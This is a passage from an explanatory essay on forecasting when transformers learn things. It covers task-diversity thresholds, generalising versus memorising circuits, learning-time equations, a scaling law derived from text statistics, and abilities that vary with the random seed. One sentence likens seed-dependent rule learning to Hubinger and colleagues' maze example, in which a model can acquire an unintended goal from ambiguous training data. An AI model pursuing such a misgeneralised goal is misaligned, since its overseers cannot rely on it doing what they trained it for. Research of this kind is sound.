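This departs further from Bayesian prediction than the 2023 result did. An ideal predictor with the cap as its prior gives no probability to tasks outside it, so at best it can choose the nearest task inside. The transformers outperformed it on tasks outside the cap. The two predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues compare don't cover this case, because their generalising predictor uses the distribution that the training tasks came from, which here is the cap. A preference for simpler rules might still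 explain the result, since a rule that works on the whole sphere doesn't have to encode where the cap is. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce this behaviour.

The missing region is smaller than one might expect from the angles. By a simple calculation, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Every task outside such a cap is also the negative of one inside. That can't be enough for generalisation on its own, because it is also true of a 90° cap, where generalisation failed. Still, the tasks at the far end were at least 55° from anything in a 120° cap, so the transformers did extrapolate, though over a small part of the space.

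Goddard and colleagues then varied both the width of the cap and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, across 480 models. With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. They needed both many tasks and a wide cap to do well everywhere. The number of distinct tasks is therefore not enough to predict how far a model will generalise.

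The critical angle stayed near 120° for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for tasks with as few as three dimensions, while the 2023 threshold doubled whenever the dimension doubled. A similar transition appeared for a classification task and for functions computed by a tiny neural network, although in one version of the neural network task it came at about 60°.

All the test tasks still had the same form as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers largely failed when the type of function changed, or when the new task vectors were at right angles to all the old ones. They suspect the result depends on both the kind of change and the diversity of the training data.

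### Inside a small transformer

These studies mostly infer a transformer's strategy from its predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the network itself in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and K corresponds to M.

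To find which internal connections mattered, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. When the transformer generalised well, it used the pair of attention heads that completes "A B … A" with "B". Here the second head collects what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state, a method that works for any chain, including new ones.

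The best memorising strategy used a different circuit, which built a summary of the whole prompt that identified the chain. Later layers used this summary to recall the chain's probabilities from the weights. The circuit needed both attention layers and both fully connected layers.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains, K. The first arises because generalising and memorising compete during training, as in Reddy's earlier work. The generalising circuit forms abruptly after a number of steps that doesn't depend on K, so it appears only if there are enough chains to delay memorisation beyond that point. The second arises from the network's limited capacity, since it can't reliably store and retrieve too many chains. Between the two thresholds, the transformer generalises for a while and then memorises.

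The length of that intermediate period grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold. Halving the distance to K₂ would make the period about four times as long, and at K₂ it would become infinite. One would expect this pattern from a true threshold rather than a slow return, but it is extrapolated from finite runs, and the researchers present permanent generalisation above K₂ as a hypothesis. Reddy also co-wrote the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

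If regression works the same way, the 2023 threshold is probably the second kind, because it separates the numbers of tasks at which more training leads to memorising from those at which it doesn't. A limit on capacity would explain why the threshold rose when Raventós and colleagues enlarged their small model. It is harder to reconcile with their main model, where extra width made no visible difference.

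In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that some architectures also allow this circuit to generalise optimally. The mechanism a network uses therefore can't be identified from good performance on new tasks alone. In their two-layer transformers, it could be identified from the attention patterns. The network was generalising when its second layer focused on states that had previously followed the current one, and memorising when that layer spread its attention over the whole prompt.

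## Predicting when learning happens from equations and from text statistics

Raventós and colleagues found the task diversity threshold by training many transformers and comparing them afterwards. Ganguli has also used measurements of a network's training data to predict when the network will learn something. This work goes back to 2013, well before large language models.

### Learning times in a linear network

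In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations for a linear network with two layers of weights. The network multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, so it can't compute anything a single matrix couldn't. Its training is still complicated, because the best change to each layer depends on the other layer's current weights.

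A standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, for instance, the difference between plants and animals would be a strong pattern because it affects many features, while the difference between two kinds of fish would be a weak one. Let u be how much of a pattern the network currently represents, which is the product of the pattern's weight in the first layer and its weight in the second. Learning is complete when u = s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the patterns don't interfere with each other at the start, then

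τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. When u is close to zero, the right-hand side is too, so almost nothing happens for a while. But the growth is exponential, and u eventually shoots up and levels off at s. The time at which the network has learned half of the pattern is

t½ = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value of u. With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04τ and a pattern of strength 1 after 3.45τ. At a learning rate of 0.001, that means about 1,040 and 3,450 passes through the data.

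The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ/s, regardless of the starting value. If u₀ shrinks from a thousandth to a millionth, the wait for the weaker pattern doubles to 6.9τ but its rise still takes 2.2τ, so learning looks more abrupt.

This is a forecast because s comes from the data and u₀ from the initial weights, both of which are available before training. It passes the test of understanding that Ganguli borrows from Feynman, but it applies to a network that nobody would use in practice. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a network with a nonlinear activation function. Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear match is "likely to be problem dependent".

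### From linear networks to attention

Ganguli is also a co-author of Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), *Alternating Gradient Flows*, which extends such predictions to several other two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Every hidden unit begins dormant, with almost no effect on the output. The theory tracks how well each dormant unit's output matches the error that the active units leave. The first unit to build up enough of this match becomes active, the loss drops, and the process repeats on the remaining error. This gives the order, timing and size of the drops. The theory covers a simplified transformer that learns regression from its prompt with linear attention, which Lu and colleagues also used. Its heads learn one direction of variation in the inputs at a time, largest first, and the minimum wait for a direction with half the variance is four times as long.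 Halving the starting weights doubles the minimum wait, whereas halving u₀ in the linear network delays the pattern of strength 1 by only 10%. Each prompt has a new rule, so the theory doesn't address the task diversity threshold.

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain why attention in particular tends to produce long plateaus. In their toy model, only one of the T input tokens matters. Attention is spread evenly at first, so the relevant token gets 1/T of it and the output weights learn slowly from a weak signal. Attention, in turn, can't improve much until the output weights are roughly right. The two layers in the linear network slow each other's learning in the same way.

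The plateau in the toy model lasts roughly in proportion to T√d, where d is the number of entries in each token's vector. Repeating the relevant token B times in the input shortens the plateau by a factor of B. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a similar task, the plateau again followed a power law, but with different exponents (0.80 for T and 1.29 for d). The exponents also changed with the optimiser and the architecture, so researchers have to measure them again for each new setting.

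Even the direction of an effect can change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied the induction head, which is the head that completes "A B … A" with "B". In their minimal model, the time until it forms grows with the square of the context length. But Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on web text and found that longer contexts reduce the number of training steps needed. This is probably because each step then covers more tokens. They fitted the equation

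steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is now the number of sequences per step and C is the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the head should form after about 2,800 steps.

The equation's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed times for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Three random seeds gave similar times in each of the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. Because the data span several orders of magnitude, predictions for single runs could still have sizeable errors despite the high correlation. Even so, this is good evidence that developers can predict when at least one important mechanism will form, once they know what to look for.

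### Deriving a scaling law from text

Nobody can solve the training equations of a large language model, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much can be learned about a language from a given amount of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, with Ganguli as one of the two senior authors, they predict how quickly the loss falls as the training text grows, assuming the model is big enough and trains for long enough.

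They start with correlations between tokens. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. "Dog" and "barked" probably appear three places apart much more often than chance, and 50 places apart only slightly more often. For each distance, these comparisons form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. This value falls roughly as n^(−β).

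A model sees only a finite sample of P tokens, so its estimates of these correlations contain random noise of about 1/√P. It can't make use of a correlation that is smaller than the noise. Tokens at distance n therefore become useful only when n^(−β) exceeds roughly 1/√P, which means that P has to be at least of order n^(2β). Turned around, this gives the prediction horizon, the number of earlier tokens that a model can usefully draw on:

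n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The next step is to ask what a longer horizon is worth. Let H(n) be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that knows the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor, H∞, and the remaining distance shrinks as n^(−γ). If a model predicts as well as possible within its horizon, its loss is H(n*), so

loss − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both exponents are properties of the text, and the formula has no other adjustable numbers. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset and measured how quickly the loss fell.

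| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data (2^(2 × 0.88)) and shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 20%. Halving that part takes about 42 times as much data.

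The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon, so the horizon is the limiting factor. If this learning is slower, it determines the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss there fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that simply count word sequences.

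They also tested the theory on separate loss curves for each context length. If the theory is right, these curves should coincide once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. The curves for the GPT-2-style models did coincide closely, which is more convincing than the match of a single slope. A Llama-style model on TinyStories is an exception. Its curves coincide best with β at about 0.65, which would give a scaling exponent of 0.25, but its overall loss fits the predicted 0.185. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

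### How far the derivation reaches

To make the prediction, a forecaster has to train at least one good model on the text. β comes from counting pairs of tokens, but there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Quite different architectures gave similar values, including a model that works by looking up word sequences, which reduces the concern that the method is circular. For WikiText, they estimated γ from only the first three context lengths, because the loss hadn't settled at longer ones.

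The measured exponent on TinyStories also falls from about 0.186 to about 0.162 as the fit includes larger datasets. The theory allows for a slowdown when the horizon approaches a model's maximum context length, but the curve's flattening at large dataset sizes is still a reason for caution when extrapolating to more data.

The tested horizon is only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. On WikiText, the correlations change slope at about 32 tokens, so the scaling exponent might also change once the horizon passes that point.

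A more recent study supports the use of γ at long range. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four public language models to measure how much each doubling of the context reduces uncertainty about the text that follows. In books and scientific papers, the gain fell as a power law over three orders of magnitude in context length, with no sign of a plateau. The exponents ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, depending on the model and the texts, close to the values of γ for TinyStories and WikiText.

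Computer code and formal proofs behaved differently. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand characters, and in proofs it peaked at a few hundred before falling. A single γ doesn't describe such data, which matters because modern training sets contain a lot of code. Lufkin and colleagues did not test the other two parts of the derivation, the pairwise correlations and the fast learning within the horizon.

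More importantly for forecasting, the theory predicts the loss but not any specific ability. Neither β nor γ measures skill at arithmetic or at writing computer viruses. The horizon doesn't necessarily show which tasks are out of reach either, because it reflects correlations across the whole text. When the horizon is 30 tokens, a model might still learn a task that depends on a word 200 tokens back if the task appears in a small part of the text where the correlations are much stronger.

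### Abilities that depend on the random seed

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in what they can do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to longer numbers and others failing.

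As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped because the successful cluster became the larger one. Someone who trained one model per size would probably also see a jump, at a size that depended on the seeds. The first successful runs appeared at three layers, below the size at which success became typical. A sharp jump in a published graph is therefore poor evidence that smaller models can't have the ability.

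The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. The researchers also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a public language model, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format, and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. The Qwen2.5 experiment is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, since most of each network started out the same and the ability tested was mainly answering with a letter.

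Their grammar experiment is more worrying. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?") from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a cruder one based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule every time but some never did, depending on the random seed. This resembles the maze with red doors in the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, where the training data fits two different goals equally well.

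Baherwani and colleagues offer a mechanism for the randomness. Besides studying the Pythia models, they trained one-layer transformers on an artificial task with 16 input bits. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The transformers learned the output bits one at a time, in sudden steps, and the order varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct input bits, the plateaus disappeared and the transformers learned the task almost immediately.

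Each head seems to search for the right set of tokens to attend to. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the tasks with intermediate numbers of relevant bits were indeed the hardest. Adding more heads helped more than making each head bigger, as expected if the heads search in parallel. Parallel search would also explain why larger Pythia models tend to acquire abilities earlier.

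These results seem to conflict with the regular timing that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues measured whether any head attends to the right place in a repeated random sequence, while Baherwani and colleagues required the model to give the right answer to a particular prompt. A model may form its first copying head at the usual time and still need others before it can copy a given string of numbers. Neither study tested this explanation.

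### Why averages are predictable and single runs are not

This kind of randomness is compatible with a smooth and repeatable loss. Suppose a model could learn 10,000 equally important abilities, and by some point in training it has a 50% chance of having learned each one, independently of the rest. In about 95% of runs, the model will have learned between 4,900 and 5,100 abilities. Two runs will therefore have almost the same loss, but about half of the abilities will have been learned in one run but not the other. A forecaster could predict the loss very accurately and still do no better than chance at predicting whether a run has learned a particular ability.

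Averaging over runs has a similar effect. If the chance of learning an ability rises steadily from 10% to 90% as models grow, the average score of 100 runs at each size will also rise steadily, even though each run either has the ability or lacks it.

Real abilities aren't independent, since many share mechanisms such as the induction head. When a shared mechanism forms, many abilities can improve together, and the loss may visibly dip. Abilities that rely on something more specialised improve without a visible dip in the loss. In the Qwen experiment, the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU did not. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the Pythia research, likewise reports that models of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in their abilities.

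Much of the randomness comes from the model's initial weights, which developers know. In the simplified transformer of Kunin and colleagues, one can calculate from those weights which head will become active first. Nobody can do this for a full-size language model, so forecasters have to estimate the odds of each outcome.

Estimating the odds takes many training runs, which is practical for small models but not for the largest. Scale helps with any given ability, as it did in the Pythia models, but the seed is likely to matter most for abilities that models are only just becoming able to learn, which are the ones people most want to forecast.
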